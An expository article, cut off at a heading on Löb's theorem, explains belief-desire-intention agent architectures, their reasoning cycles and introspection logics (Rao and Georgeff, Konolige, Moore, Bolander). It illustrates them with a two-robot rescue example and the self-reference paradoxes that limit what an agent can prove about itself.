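# Agents that can inspect their own goals, and how to check that their actions match them

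## Agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. In an explicit agent architecture, the program stores its beliefs, goals and plans as separate, readable data structures and computes its decisions from them. The best-studied example is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. It derives from a philosopher's account of human planning, and since the late 1980s engineers have applied it to fault diagnosis on spacecraft, air traffic management, military simulation and robot control. Part of its appeal is the hope that it will improve safety, because if a machine acts on a stored list of goals, people can read the list and use logic to determine whether the machine's actions fit it.

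### What makes an architecture explicit

Agents with explicit goals differ from systems whose goals an observer has to infer. A feedback controller, the standard device for holding a motor or a satellite on course, measures or estimates the state of the system and uses equations to calculate the next control signal. The equations may contain a target value, but they hold no record of why that value was chosen. Neural networks are even harder to interpret. Because they store knowledge as numerical weights, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) classes them as "subsymbolic", as opposed to systems that work on symbols a human can interpret. Suppose a robot controlled by a neural network drives to the exit every evening. Its goal might be to leave, to reach the charger by the door, or to stay in the light. Further observation narrows the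 possibilities, but the robot's memory has no entry where an observer could look up the goal.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define a rational agent as one that has explicit reasons for making one choice over another and could give them if asked. Other agents also decide for themselves, but opaquely. Dennis and colleagues want the same machine to have both a controller, which handles continuous motion, and a rational agent, which takes the place of a human pilot or operator. An explicit architecture therefore rarely covers a whole robot. In their satellite system, for instance, a separate layer turns numbers such as a thruster's fuel pressure into statements such as "a thruster is broken", and the agent receives only the statements.

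The definition requires the decision procedure to take the stored beliefs and goals as input, so that changing an entry can change what the agent does next. Readable storage alone doesn't meet this requirement, because a neural network could print a legible list of goals beside its decisions without the list affecting them. A BDI agent's explicit beliefs are whatever information it has, which may be incomplete or wrong.

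### From a theory of intention to programming languages

The three-part model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described people as planning agents with beliefs about the world, desires about how it should be, and intentions, which are the desires they have decided to pursue. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* gave an engineering argument for why a computer needs all three, using air traffic management as its example. A system that puts arriving aircraft in order receives wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places, so it has to store beliefs about the conditions and keep them up to date. Its desires are its many objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway, and it may be unable to meet them all.

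Beliefs, desires and a function that picks the best action given both would be enough if nothing changed while the system was deciding or acting. But the wind can shift while the system is computing a landing sequence, or while the aircraft are flying it. A system that followed decision theory would choose again after each change, which uses up time it needs for acting. An ordinary program would carry out its first choice to the end, even if that choice was out of date. Rao and Georgeff instead store the current choice as a third component, the intention, and reconsider it only when something significant has changed. They assume that the system can recognise a significant change instantly, which is a strong assumption. Their argument also applies only where deliberation is slow compared with changes in the world, because a fast enough planner could recompute everything at each step and wouldn't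 need stored intentions.

According to *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (Stringer, 2025), the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987 was the first implementation of a BDI architecture. Its first major application was monitoring and fault detection in the reaction control system of NASA's Space Shuttle, where several copies of the program managed more than 1,000 facts. In 1996, Rao published AgentSpeak, a programming language based on the BDI approach. Jason, an open-source extension of AgentSpeak, followed in 2005. Gwendolen, the language used in the examples below, grew out of Jason. Louise Dennis and a colleague presented it in 2008, aiming to make its agents verifiable by a checking program.

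Another language, GOAL, was a response to how the others defined goals. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues pointed out that the "intentions" of AgentSpeak and the "goals" of similar languages were really structures of actions, which they named goals-to-do. GOAL stores goals-to-be, which describe a state the agent is to bring about, in a goal base alongside its belief base. Someone checking the agent can then test whether it has reached that state and whether the state conflicts with another goal, while a list of steps would only let them check whether the steps had run.

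The tradition has stayed small. Stringer cites the view that programmers had little incentive to switch from mainstream languages to agent languages, since they could often get the behaviour they wanted with less effort in mainstream ones. Work on agent languages still continues. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) contains a reasoning procedure that starts by dropping all goals the agent believes are already achieved, and lets a new belief trigger a reaction within an intention the agent is already carrying out.

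### Two robots and their plans

A small example from Dennis and colleagues, used throughout, simplifies RoboCup Rescue, a widely used test scenario for mobile robots. After an earthquake, robots search the rubble of collapsed buildings for survivors. The area is a three-by-three grid of squares with one human in it. The first robot, the searcher, detects the human only when both are in the same square. It has a single goal, `leave`, which it meets once it believes that it can leave the area. It believes this if it has found the human or if it believes that all the squares are empty. The second robot, the lifter, receives a message from the searcher, drives to the human's square and removes the rubble.

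The programmer supplies each robot with a plan library, a stock of ready-made plans. Each plan has the form

`trigger : guard ← body`

The trigger is an event, typically the arrival of a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and sometimes on its goals, that must hold before the plan can apply. The body is a list of steps, or "deeds", which may add or remove beliefs, take on further goals, or call for actions. In Gwendolen `+!g` stands for taking on the goal g, `+b` and `-b` for adding and removing the belief b, `B` for "believes" and `~` for "not". Here are two of the searcher's plans and one of the lifter's, with the coordinates rewritten as Here, Next and There to make them easier to read:

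```
+!leave : { B at(Here), ~B human(Here), ~B area_empty, B unchecked(Next) }
          ← +empty(Here), -at(Here), +at(Next), move_to(Next)

+!leave : { B at(Here), B human(Here) }
          ← +found

+!free(human) : { B human(There), B at(There), ~B clear }
          ← lift(rubble)
```

The first plan applies when the searcher has the goal of leaving, believes it is in some square, has no belief that a human is there, and knows of a square it has not yet checked. The searcher then marks its present square empty and goes to the next. Under the second plan, a searcher that believes the human is in its own square records that it has found the human. This new belief triggers a further plan, which sends the message to the lifter. Under the third plan, the lifter lifts rubble when it is at the human's square and does not yet believe the square is clear.

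In the guards, `~B human(Here)` means that the agent lacks the belief that a human is there, which is weaker than believing that nobody is. A searcher with a dead sensor lacks that belief everywhere, so with these plans it would visit all nine squares, mark each one empty and conclude that it may leave while the human is under the rubble. Its records would still be entirely legible, and its steps would follow from them.

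Gwendolen has two kinds of goal, which roughly match the distinction between goals-to-be and goals-to-do. Dennis (2024) explains in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* that an agent with a "perform" goal executes a plan and then drops the goal, whether or not the plan worked. An agent with an "achieve" goal checks after executing a plan whether it now has a belief that corresponds to the goal, and if not, it looks for a plan again. The goal `leave` is an "achieve" goal, so the searcher keeps going from square to square even though no plan in its library contains a loop.

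### The reasoning cycle

The agent turns these plans into behaviour through its reasoning cycle, a loop that it runs for as long as it has something to do. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) defines the cycle rule by rule in six stages, A to F. To follow one pass, suppose the searcher is in square (0,0), its sensors show nobody there, and it has taken on the goal `leave` but has no plan for it yet.

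Stage A selects an intention to work on. In Gwendolen, an intention is a stack of rows, each pairing a deed with the event that put it there. The agent normally cycles through its intentions and skips any that are suspended, for example until the agent acquires some belief. If every intention is suspended or empty, the agent sleeps until something changes. The searcher has only one intention, so it selects that one.

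In Stage B the agent finds all plans that apply. It compares the event on the top row, here `+!leave`, with the triggers in the plan library, and then tests the guards against its beliefs. The plan for a found human does not apply, but the plan for moving on does, with (0,0) as Here and any of the eight other squares as Next. If no plan had applied, the agent would have flagged the goal as a problem and kept it, in case a later change of belief made some plan usable.

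Stage C picks one of the applicable plans, by default the first on the list, and puts its deeds on the stack. If Next is (0,1), the intention now looks like this, with the top row due first:

| Event | Deed |
|---|---|
| +!leave | +empty(0,0) |
| +!leave | -at(0,0) |
| +!leave | +at(0,1) |
| +!leave | move_to(0,1) |
| start | +!leave |

The bottom row makes `leave` an achieve goal. When the agent reaches that row, it tests whether it believes `leave`, and if it does not, it plans again.

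Stage D executes only the top deed, which adds `empty(0,0)` to the searcher's belief base. Adding a belief is an event, so the agent also opens a new intention to record that event, in case some plan reacts to the belief. No plan does here, so the agent discards the event when its turn comes.

In Stage E the agent polls its sensors and collects messages. A new observation becomes an intention to add a belief to the belief base, which the agent carries out in a later pass, so there is a short lag between sensing and believing. Stage F turns each message in the inbox into an event for a plan to handle. If no plan handles it, the content of the message may be lost. After Stage F, the cycle returns to Stage A.

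One pass has therefore changed one belief without moving the searcher. The searcher moves only when this intention has had three more turns, and its plan adds the belief `at(0,1)` before the move. For a moment, the belief base lists the robot in a square it has not reached. The lifter's programmer wrote its plan to move first and update the belief afterwards.

Taking intentions in turn can cause worse problems than that. In an exercise in Dennis's manual, a robot finds rubble at (0,2) and switches on its warning lights in order to lift it. A siren sounds, and a second intention sends the robot to (0,0). When the first intention resumes, the robot performs the lift in the wrong place, even though each intention makes sense alone. The programmer can prevent this with a special deed that locks an intention, so that the agent finishes the sequence before turning to anything else, but has to foresee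 the need for it.

Other BDI languages arrange the loop differently. The AgentSpeak cycle in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) has nine steps. It begins with messages, then selects an event, finds plans for it, and selects an intention to execute. Gwendolen has no separate stage for selecting events, because every event becomes an intention. In all these languages, stored beliefs and events determine which plans are available, and the chosen plan supplies the next step. The programmer still has to foresee the situations the agent will face. Stringer counts this among the main limits of traditional BDI agents, because an agent may have no alternative if its plans stop working when the environment changes.

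### Goals, intentions and the notation for them

The cycle distinguishes desires, declared goals, intentions and actions, which everyday language conflates. A desire, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, is any objective the system has, and a system may have desires that cannot all be satisfied. A declared goal is a goal stored in the agent's goal base. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, together with the plan it has chosen to achieve it. An action is what the agent sends to the machinery outside it, such as the command `move_to(0,1)` to the motors.

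The searcher shows why it is useful to distinguish goals from intentions. It has the goal `leave` before Stage C, but has a plan for it only after that stage. An agent can also hold a declared goal for a long time while no plan in its library applies, so someone who read only the goal base would be misled about what the agent was about to do.

Dennis and colleagues give these notions exact definitions over the agent's data, and logical formulas about agents use the following symbols:

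- B f: the agent believes f, which is to say that f follows from its stored beliefs.
- G f: the agent has the goal f, which is to say that f is in its goal base.
- I f: the agent intends f, which is to say that f is in its goal base and the agent has selected a plan for it.
- A f: the agent has just done f, which is to say that f was the last action to change the environment and this agent took it.
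- □ f: f holds at every moment from now on.
- ◇ f: f holds at some moment from now on.

A subscript names the agent, s for the searcher and l for the lifter. With ⇒ for "if … then" and ∨ for "or", one can write

Bₗ human(X,Y) ⇒ ◇( Iₗ free(human) ∨ Bₗ free(human) )

which reads: if the lifter believes that the human is in square (X,Y), then at some moment it will either intend to free the human or believe that the human is free. A program can prove statements of this kind about the robots by searching all their possible runs, and other formulas lay down how goals and intentions ought to hang together. The operator I is narrower than Gwendolen's own use of "intention", since the language also creates intention stacks for events with no goal behind them, such as the arrival of the belief `found`.

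Everything these definitions refer to is visible to a programmer, who can turn on detailed logging to print the searcher's belief base, goal base and intentions after each stage of the cycle. This leaves open whether the agent itself can read this state correctly and whether its actions follow from it.

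## What it means for an agent to inspect its own mental states

An agent introspects when it forms true beliefs about its own beliefs, goals, intentions or abilities. Many logicians assume this as an axiom, so every agent in their theories has complete knowledge of its own mind. Other researchers treat introspection as a computation, which takes time and can stop before it finishes. Designers of agent languages provide it as commands that let a program look up entries in its own data. The searcher and the lifter have only such commands, so theorems that depend on the axiom may not hold for them.

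### Self-knowledge by axiom

With ¬ for "not", the two standard axioms for beliefs about one's own beliefs are:

- Positive introspection: B f ⇒ B B f
- Negative introspection: ¬B f ⇒ B ¬B f

Under positive introspection, an agent that believes f also believes that it believes f. Under negative introspection, an agent that does not believe f believes that it does not believe f. For example, a searcher that has no belief about whether a human is in square (0,0) would believe that it has no such belief.

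Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, adopted both axioms and added others for goals and intentions:

- G f ⇒ B G f: an agent that has a goal believes that it has it.
- I f ⇒ B I f: an agent that intends something believes that it intends it.
- I f ⇒ G I f: an agent that intends something has the goal of intending it.

A further axiom makes the agent aware of every basic action that has just taken place, though not of whether the action succeeded.

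The agent satisfies the axioms without doing any work, because of how these logics define belief. The logician represents an agent's uncertainty by a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be for all the agent can tell, and counts f as believed if f holds in all of them. Suppose the searcher has ruled out all squares but (1,2) and (2,2). The human is in the first square in some of its possible worlds and in the second in the rest, so the searcher believes that the human is in one of the two but has no belief about which. To evaluate a belief about a belief, the logician asks which worlds the agent would consider possible if it were in each of these worlds. Both axioms hold if the agent would always consider the original set possible.

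Negative introspection shows how this works. The searcher does not believe that the human is in (1,2), because the human is in (2,2) in at least one of the worlds it considers possible. In every world it considers possible, the searcher also considers that (2,2) world possible, so it does not believe that the human is in (1,2). Since this is true in all of those worlds, the searcher believes that it does not believe the human is in (1,2). For goals and intentions, it is enough to require that the agent have the same ones in every world it considers possible.

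The logician imposes a condition on a set of worlds, and it follows that the agent has perfect self-knowledge at every moment, without inspecting its beliefs. This self-knowledge has no upper limit, since B f implies B B f, which implies B B B f, and so on. The searcher's belief base contains the entry `at(0,0)`, but no entry recording that the searcher believes this, let alone an infinite series of such entries.

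The same definition makes the agent believe every logical consequence of its beliefs, a defect known as logical omniscience. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge it and mention a weaker semantics that would partly remove it, but keep the traditional one. *Belief and Incompleteness* (Konolige, 1985) illustrates the problem with a conversation between two imaginary chess programs. The first program asks whether the second knows the rules of chess, and it does. Since the rules determine whether White can force a win, the first program infers that the second must know the answer. The second reflects and agrees, and they decide that there is no reason to play. But no computer could search all possible games to find out, so the second program is wrong about what it knows. It made this mistake by applying the standard logic of belief to itself.

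Under Rao and Georgeff's axioms, if an agent has a goal or intention, then it believes that it has it, but it can also believe that it has a goal it lacks. Rao and Georgeff point out that strengthening each "if … then" to "if and only if" removes this kind of error. The stronger version also makes the agent aware of the goals it does not have. If it lacks the goal f, it does not believe that it has f. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe this, and because it also believes the equivalence, it concludes that it lacks f. However, B G f and G f now mean the same thing, so the logic can no longer describe an agent that is wrong about its goals.

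Moore's *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985) summarises a more modest idealisation suggested by David Israel, the axiom B f ⇒ ¬B ¬B f, under which an agent that believes f does not believe that it doesn't believe f. Israel was thinking of the oddity of asserting "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". An agent that satisfies this axiom may overlook many of its own beliefs, but it never denies one that it holds. That is closer to what one could hope for from a program with limited time, because noticing all of its beliefs would require a great deal of work.

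### Self-knowledge by computation

*A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) describes agents that do not see every consequence of their beliefs. It replaces possible worlds with an initial stock of sentences in an internal language and a deduction process that derives some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. The agent believes the sentences in the stock and those the process derives. *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection* (Konolige, 1985) concentrates on a robot's knowledge of its own beliefs. The theory was meant both to describe introspection as it exists and to give engineers an effective way of building it into robots.

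In this model, a robot can find out whether it believes p by querying its own deduction process for p. If the process derives p, the robot adds the belief B p, and if the process ends without deriving p, it adds ¬B p. Its beliefs about itself are complete if it has B p for everything it believes and ¬B p for everything it does not. They are correct if it has B p only when it believes p, and ¬B p only when it does not.

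Moore shows that an ideal reasoner with consistent and complete beliefs about its own beliefs cannot be wrong about what it believes. Suppose it believes B p although it does not believe p. Because its self-beliefs are complete, it also believes ¬B p, which contradicts B p. A robot with limited resources has no such guarantee, since it may never add ¬B p to its beliefs.

The reliability of the query method depends on why the deduction process is incomplete. Konolige's chess paper, which appears in full in Moore's report, lists several reasons: the agent's inference rules may be too weak, it may set some beliefs aside as irrelevant to a query, or it may run out of resources after making only some of the possible inferences. Introspection depends on how the agent rations its effort. A chess program with what Konolige calls a local cost bound follows every line of play to a fixed depth, whatever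 else it is working on. Its inferences are predictable, so it gives the same answer each time it asks itself whether it believes that White can win. A "no" then correctly reports its beliefs, even if a forced win exists just beyond its search depth.

A global limit on computation, such as one second of computing time shared among all lines of inference, makes an agent's answer about whether it believes p depend on what else it is computing. It may report that it does not believe p and then derive p a moment later. Konolige concedes that this complicates the concept of belief, because one must distinguish the agent's initial beliefs from those it could reach with some amount of effort, and a single operator B cannot express the difference. A "yes" is safer than a "no", because an agent that answers "yes" has already derived p.

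Konolige also gave the logic a second operator, which expresses that an agent can derive p from a particular set of sentences. One can use it to state that certain facts are the only ones the agent has that bear on p. If that statement is true and p does not follow from those facts under the agent's rules, then the agent does not believe p. This establishes ignorance without searching the whole belief base.

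Other researchers built time or effort into the logic itself. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-logics* describes eight systems, called *step-logics*, in which an agent reasons in numbered steps. The agent's beliefs change from one step to the next, but at any step it has only finitely many, so it can inspect them all. The most advanced system gives the agent knowledge of itself and of time and lets it retract beliefs. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) also model the growth of beliefs as a finite computation, but leave the choice of mechanism open. They prove that if the mechanism meets certain constraints, one agent can soundly reason about another's beliefs by running the other's mechanism on its own machine.

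### Conclusions drawn from one's own ignorance

An agent can also learn about the world by introspecting. Moore, for example, concludes that he has no older brother because he believes he would know if he had one, and he knows of none. Nobody told him this, and he did not piece it together from evidence. Similarly, in its first plan, the searcher marks its square as empty when it has no belief that a human is there.

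Moore called the logic of such inferences autoepistemic logic, meaning the logic of knowledge about oneself. It describes an ideally rational agent that starts from a set of premises A and arrives at a total set of beliefs T. This set has to satisfy the equation

T = the logical consequences of A ∪ { B f : f is in T } ∪ { ¬B f : f is not in T }

where ∪ joins sets together. The agent reasons from its premises, plus a true statement about each thing it believes, plus a true statement about each thing it does not believe. Moore calls a set T that satisfies the equation a stable expansion of A. The equation is a fixed-point definition, because T appears on both sides, and it gives no recipe for constructing T. One has to guess a set, add the statements about belief that fit the guess, and check that reasoning from them leads back to exactly the same set. Depending on the premises, this can succeed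 once, several times or never.

**{ ¬B p ⇒ q } has one stable expansion, which contains q but not p.** Let p be "a human is in (0,0)" and q be "square (0,0) is empty". Suppose first that the agent guesses a belief set T that does not contain p. It then reasons from ¬B p and the premise, and derives q. It cannot derive p, so the guess was right. Now suppose that T does contain p. The agent then has B p instead of ¬B p, so nothing follows from the premise. It has no other way to derive p, so this guess fails.

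If the searcher's sensor now reports a human in the square, p becomes a premise, and the agent can no longer conclude ¬B p or q. The added premise has removed a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. Moore insists that the original inference was still valid, not just a plausible guess, because q must be true if the original premise is true and the agent really lacks the belief p. The searcher with the dead sensor is right that it has no belief that a human is there, but its premise is false, because lacking that belief no longer means the square is empty.

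The premise set { B p ⇒ p } allows two sets of beliefs. Let p be "the rubble is gone", so that the lifter's premise is "if I believe that the rubble is gone, then it is gone", and let T be a guess at everything the lifter believes. If T lacks p, the lifter has ¬B p, so the premise doesn't apply, nothing yields p, and the guess holds. If T contains p, the lifter has B p, from which the premise yields p, so this guess holds too. In the second case, the lifter believes that the rubble is gone only because it believes so.

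Every ideally rational agent in Moore's logic accepts B p ⇒ p as a conclusion, since it takes its own beliefs to be true. But if the agent starts from B p ⇒ p as a premise, it can use it to support any belief. *Ideal Introspective Belief* (Konolige, 1992) blocks this circular reasoning by changing the equation. The agent may still assume ¬B f for every f it expects not to believe, but it may add B f only after it has derived f. Only the first of the lifter's two belief sets then remains.

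Konolige could not also drop the negative assumptions. An agent can infer B f from f alone, but a rule for inferring ¬B f would have to account for everything the agent could ever derive, including whatever follows from ¬B f itself. This makes negative introspection harder for a program than positive introspection. The program needs only one derivation to establish that it believes something, but must rule out every possible derivation to establish that it doesn't.

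An ideally rational agent could not have ¬B p ⇒ p ("if I don't believe p, then p is true") as its only premise, because no guess T at its full set of beliefs works. If T lacks p, the agent has ¬B p and derives p, which contradicts the guess. If T contains p, the agent has B p, so the premise doesn't yield p and nothing else supports it.

A program can run such a rule. Given a plan with the guard `~B p` and the body `+p`, an agent finds that it lacks p, adds it and continues. p then stays in the belief base, although its only justification was its absence. The program avoids the contradiction because it tests its beliefs before it changes them, and the reasoning cycle doesn't require it to repeat the test afterwards. The premises { ¬B p ⇒ q, ¬B q ⇒ p } also pose a problem, because they have two stable expansions, one with p and one with q, and logic gives no reason to prefer either. In Gwendolen,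 two plans with these guards would produce whichever belief the programmer's ordering of the plans favoured.

Konolige gives a less contrived example of beliefs with no stable expansion. An agent believes that the office copier is broken. It also believes that if it has no belief that the repairman has arrived, the copier must be working. Together, these imply that the agent believes the repairman has arrived, but it finds no grounds for that belief. If one adds the premise "if I believe that he has arrived, then he has", the agent concludes that the repairman is there by reasoning about its own beliefs, without checking anything outside them.

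Moore presents the logic as a standard towards which a reasoner should converge as its time and memory grow, and says that it is not a plausible model of any finite agent. The premises it needs can also be hard to justify. *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference* considers how a program might determine that pigs have no wings. It rejects the premise that if any creature has wings, this follows from what the program knows. A program would need exhaustive knowledge of the world's creatures to justify that premise. The searcher can more easily justify the same kind of assumption because it concerns a single square within range of its sensor.

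### What a program can look up about itself

In *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) designed a program that would use knowledge of itself to control its own reasoning. A store of facts gives little guidance about which conclusions to draw from it, and experience had shown that drawing particular conclusions from facts alone is, in general, intractable. The program therefore treats each inference as an action, which it can deliberate about like any other. To do this, it needs descriptions of its concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions, inferences, actions and skills. Doyle put all of these into a single language so that the program could reason about its intentions in the same terms as about anything else.

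Doyle's design is much more ambitious than a test on a belief base. It includes a history of actions and records of the program's deliberations, and a separate component tracks the justifications for the program's beliefs. Such a program could look up its intentions and why it had adopted them. Doyle warned that the techniques need unusually large overhead in time, space and notation, but argued that builders of intelligent machines would have to accept it. Most designers of agent languages did not accept it, and instead gave their agents access to a few selected parts of their state.

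The Procedural Reasoning System came closest to Doyle's idea. Its programmers could write meta-level plans, which have the same format as ordinary plans but react to facts about the system itself, such as that several plans apply to the current goal. The searcher could use a meta-level plan to compare the eight squares it might move to from (0,0) and choose the nearest, instead of taking the first on the list. If several meta-level plans apply, the system has to choose among those too, so at some level it must pick one without deliberating.

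AGENT-0, a language that Yoav Shoham introduced in the early 1990s, gives each rule a "mental condition", which the agent tests against its beliefs and commitments. A commitment is a promise to perform an action at a particular time. The agent can check whether it has already promised to do something at noon, but it cannot check what the promise was for, because the language stores no goals.

In GOAL, by contrast, rules can test what the agent believes and which states it still wants to bring about. A searcher could therefore behave differently if it also had the goal of saving its battery. But the goal base holds only descriptions of desired states, so no rule can consult the agent's plan for reaching them.

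Jason offers the widest choice of the three. Ordinary guards test beliefs, while built-in commands test whether the agent has a given desire (`.desire`) or intention (`.intend`) and find the plans in its library that are relevant to a given event (`.relevant_plans`). Jason also labels each belief with its source, which may be the agent's sensors, the agent itself or another agent. A lifter written in Jason could therefore tell that its belief about the human's location came from the searcher, and ignore that belief if the searcher's sensor was known to be faulty. These commands show only the present state, so `.desire` fails for a goal the agent has dropped, just as it does for one the agent never had.

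These tests are all accurate because they read the same data the agent uses to compute its decisions. But a successful test records nothing. When the searcher evaluates a guard that mentions the goal `leave`, it uses the fact that it has this goal without forming a belief that it has it, and introspection strictly requires such a belief. The programmer can add one, say `pursuing(leave)`. This is a copy, so if the agent drops the goal without deleting the copy, it will have a false belief about itself. Reading the original each time is more reliable, though it gives the agent nothing to reason about later or send in a message.

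A person at a screen can usually see more of an agent's mental state than the agent can. Active Components' *Chapter 4. Introspector* describes a tool that comes with Jadex, another platform for BDI agents. The tool displays an agent's beliefs, goals and plans in separate tabs, and a debugger shows how the agent selects and executes its plans. The user can also change the agent's state. Despite the tool's name, the user does the inspecting, and the agent learns nothing from it.

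Like the axioms, commands and operators of this kind refer to particular beliefs or goals and cannot be used to write a sentence that refers to itself. More expressive notations can, and *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) examines the paradoxes that result.

### Questions a robot can answer about itself

Dennis and Fisher (2020), in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, locate a robot's self-awareness in its explicit agent. Because this agent exposes its intentions, they can use it to explain and verify what the robot does. How much self-awareness this provides depends on which questions can be answered from the data. The table lists some of these questions for the searcher at the moment when it has chosen to move on from (0,0) but has not yet executed the first step.

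| Question | Where the answer is | The searcher's case |
|---|---|---|
| What do I believe? | Belief base | It is at (0,0), and other squares remain unchecked |
| What do I have no belief about? | Failed look-up in the belief base | No entry for a human at (0,0) |
| What do I want to achieve? | Goal base | `leave` |
| Have I chosen a plan for it? | Intention stack | Yes, the plan for moving on |
| What will I do next? | Rows of the stack, from the top | Mark (0,0) empty, update its position, move to (0,1) |
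| What is this step for? | Event stored beside the step | The arrival of the goal `leave` |
| What else could I do? | Plan library, with guards tested against the beliefs | Go to one of seven other squares |
| What have I done so far? | A log, or beliefs that earlier plans left behind | No squares marked empty yet |
| Why do I have this goal? | Event stored beside the step that introduced it | `start`, and nothing before it |
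| Can I achieve it? | No entry | Unknown |

The searcher's plans can use only the first three answers, because guards in Gwendolen test beliefs and goals. The programmer can read the others in the detailed log. In Jason or the Procedural Reasoning System, the agent itself could obtain some of them.

The lifter's goal can be traced further back than the searcher's. The lifter acquires the goal of freeing the human when a message leads it to believe that the human is in a certain square. While the intention is still on the stack, someone could trace the goal to that belief, and a source label on the belief would lead back to the searcher. For the searcher's goal `leave`, the trail ends at `start`, because the programmer put the goal there. The programmer presumably reasoned that a rescue robot should get out once it has nothing more to look for, but the robot has no record of that reason. Knowing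 why one has a goal therefore requires records that reading the goal does not. The stack holds these records only until the agent executes the step and removes the row together with the event. After that, the agent can no longer say why it acted unless it keeps something like Doyle's deliberation records.

Ability is even harder for an agent to check. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent with a goal believes that some course of events open to it would achieve the goal, but this belief comes from an axiom, not from examining itself. To guarantee that the belief is true, they consider a further axiom that makes everything the agent believes true. They admit that real agents often cannot satisfy this axiom, because they would need true beliefs about whether their intentions will be realised. Having an applicable plan does not prove ability either. The searcher with the dead sensor has an applicable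 plan in every square and will carry it out flawlessly, but it cannot find anyone.

An agent can still answer part of the question by introspection. Moore observes that someone who can dial, and knows that they have to dial Smith's number, can't telephone Smith without knowing what the number is. An agent can carry out a plan only if it knows which concrete actions the plan describes and whether any conditions in the plan hold. It can check whether it knows these things by consulting its beliefs, as Gwendolen does whenever it tests a guard. The lifter's plan for removing the rubble does not apply until the lifter believes that the human is in some particular square. If it has the goal but has received no message, the test fails, which correctly shows that it lacks the information to proceed. But the lifter can have a well-founded belief about whether its arm is strong enough to raise the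 rubble only if something monitors its lifts and records the results.

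## What an agent cannot prove about itself

An agent that can look up its own beliefs may still be unable to show that they are reliable. If its language lets it refer to its own sentences, some natural assumptions about self-knowledge contradict each other. If it acts only on what it can prove, it cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. The searcher and the lifter avoid both problems because their self-inspection is so simple, which is also largely why an outside program can examine everything they might do.

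### Beliefs that refer to themselves

In the formulas used so far, B is an operator that attaches to a particular formula, as in B human(0,0). One can also treat belief as a predicate, which applies to the names of sentences much as "heavy" applies to the names of objects. B⌜p⌝ then means that the agent believes the sentence p, and the corner marks turn p into its name. Since a variable can stand in for a name, the lifter could hold the belief

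∀x ( Bₛ(x) ⇒ Bₗ(x) )

which reads: for every sentence x, if the searcher believes x, then the lifter believes x. As Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, points out, operators cannot express this, because they attach only to complete formulas. Perlis, in *Languages with Self Reference II*, wants an intelligent reasoner to be able to represent that it has a false belief, meaning that there is some sentence which it believes and which is not true. An agent that expects to make mistakes needs a variable for this. If it could name the false belief, it would drop it.

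The same freedom allows sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose a robot keeps a numbered list of sentences to consider, and line 17 reads "I do not know the sentence on line 17". This sentence is true exactly when the robot doesn't know it. Taking away the list would not help, because Kurt Gödel showed how to number sentences so that arithmetic can describe them. With K for "the agent knows" and ⇔ for "if and only if", one can construct a sentence d for which arithmetic proves

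d ⇔ ¬K⌜d⌝

In 1963, Richard Montague showed that such a sentence makes some plausible assumptions about knowledge inconsistent. In Bolander's version there are four:

- K⌜p⌝ ⇒ p: whatever the agent knows is true.
- K⌜K⌜p⌝ ⇒ p⌝: the agent knows this about itself.
- K⌜p ⇒ q⌝ ⇒ (K⌜p⌝ ⇒ K⌜q⌝): the agent knows what follows directly from two things it knows.
- K⌜p⌝ for every theorem p of arithmetic.

The contradiction takes three steps:

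1. Arithmetic proves (K⌜d⌝ ⇒ d) ⇒ d. If d were false, the agent would know d, and K⌜d⌝ ⇒ d would then make d true after all.
2. The agent knows the formula in step 1, because it is a theorem of arithmetic. It also knows K⌜d⌝ ⇒ d, by the second assumption. By the third, it knows d.
3. Since the agent knows d, d is true. But d is true only if the agent does not know it.

In 1980, Richmond Thomason showed that dropping the first assumption doesn't help. His agent need not be right about anything. It only believes that its beliefs are true, has positive introspection and never believes an outright contradiction. The first two steps still work with B in place of K, so the agent believes d. By positive introspection, it believes that it believes d. But it also believes that d implies ¬B⌜d⌝, so it believes the contradiction that it both does and does not believe d.

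Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque replied in 1988 that the assumptions are safe if they apply only to "regular" sentences, in which the predicate attaches to a specific formula and never to a bare variable. Constructing d requires a formula with a bare variable, so d is not regular. Perlis's sentence about having a false belief isn't regular either. An agent can still express much of what it might want to. It can know Mike's telephone number, because "there is a number x such that the agent knows that Mike's number is x" puts the variable inside a specific formula. The lifter can also believe that if the searcher believes there is a human in some square, then there is one. But it can no longer express "the searcher reports only what it believes", which covers sentences of every kind, so the programmer would have to supply a separate belief for each type of message.

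Later work recovered part of this. Morreau and Kraus (1998) allowed bare variables inside a guard that, in Bolander's version of their proof, limits them to regular sentences. This is enough for the lifter's belief about the searcher's honesty, as long as the searcher's reports are regular. Bolander then allowed unguarded variables too, provided that the belief predicate is not negated. An agent can therefore believe that it believes something about love. But it cannot safely believe "there is a sentence with property A that I do not believe". If that is the only sentence with property A, the agent is back at line 17. Agents need exactly this form to reason about their own ignorance.

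*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics become inconsistent once these self-referential sentences are available. One is KD45, a logic of belief that includes both introspection axioms. The paper keeps the sentences and offers two weaker logics for reflective agents. Rao and Georgeff's theory is safe without these changes, as long as B remains an operator.

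### Löb's theorem

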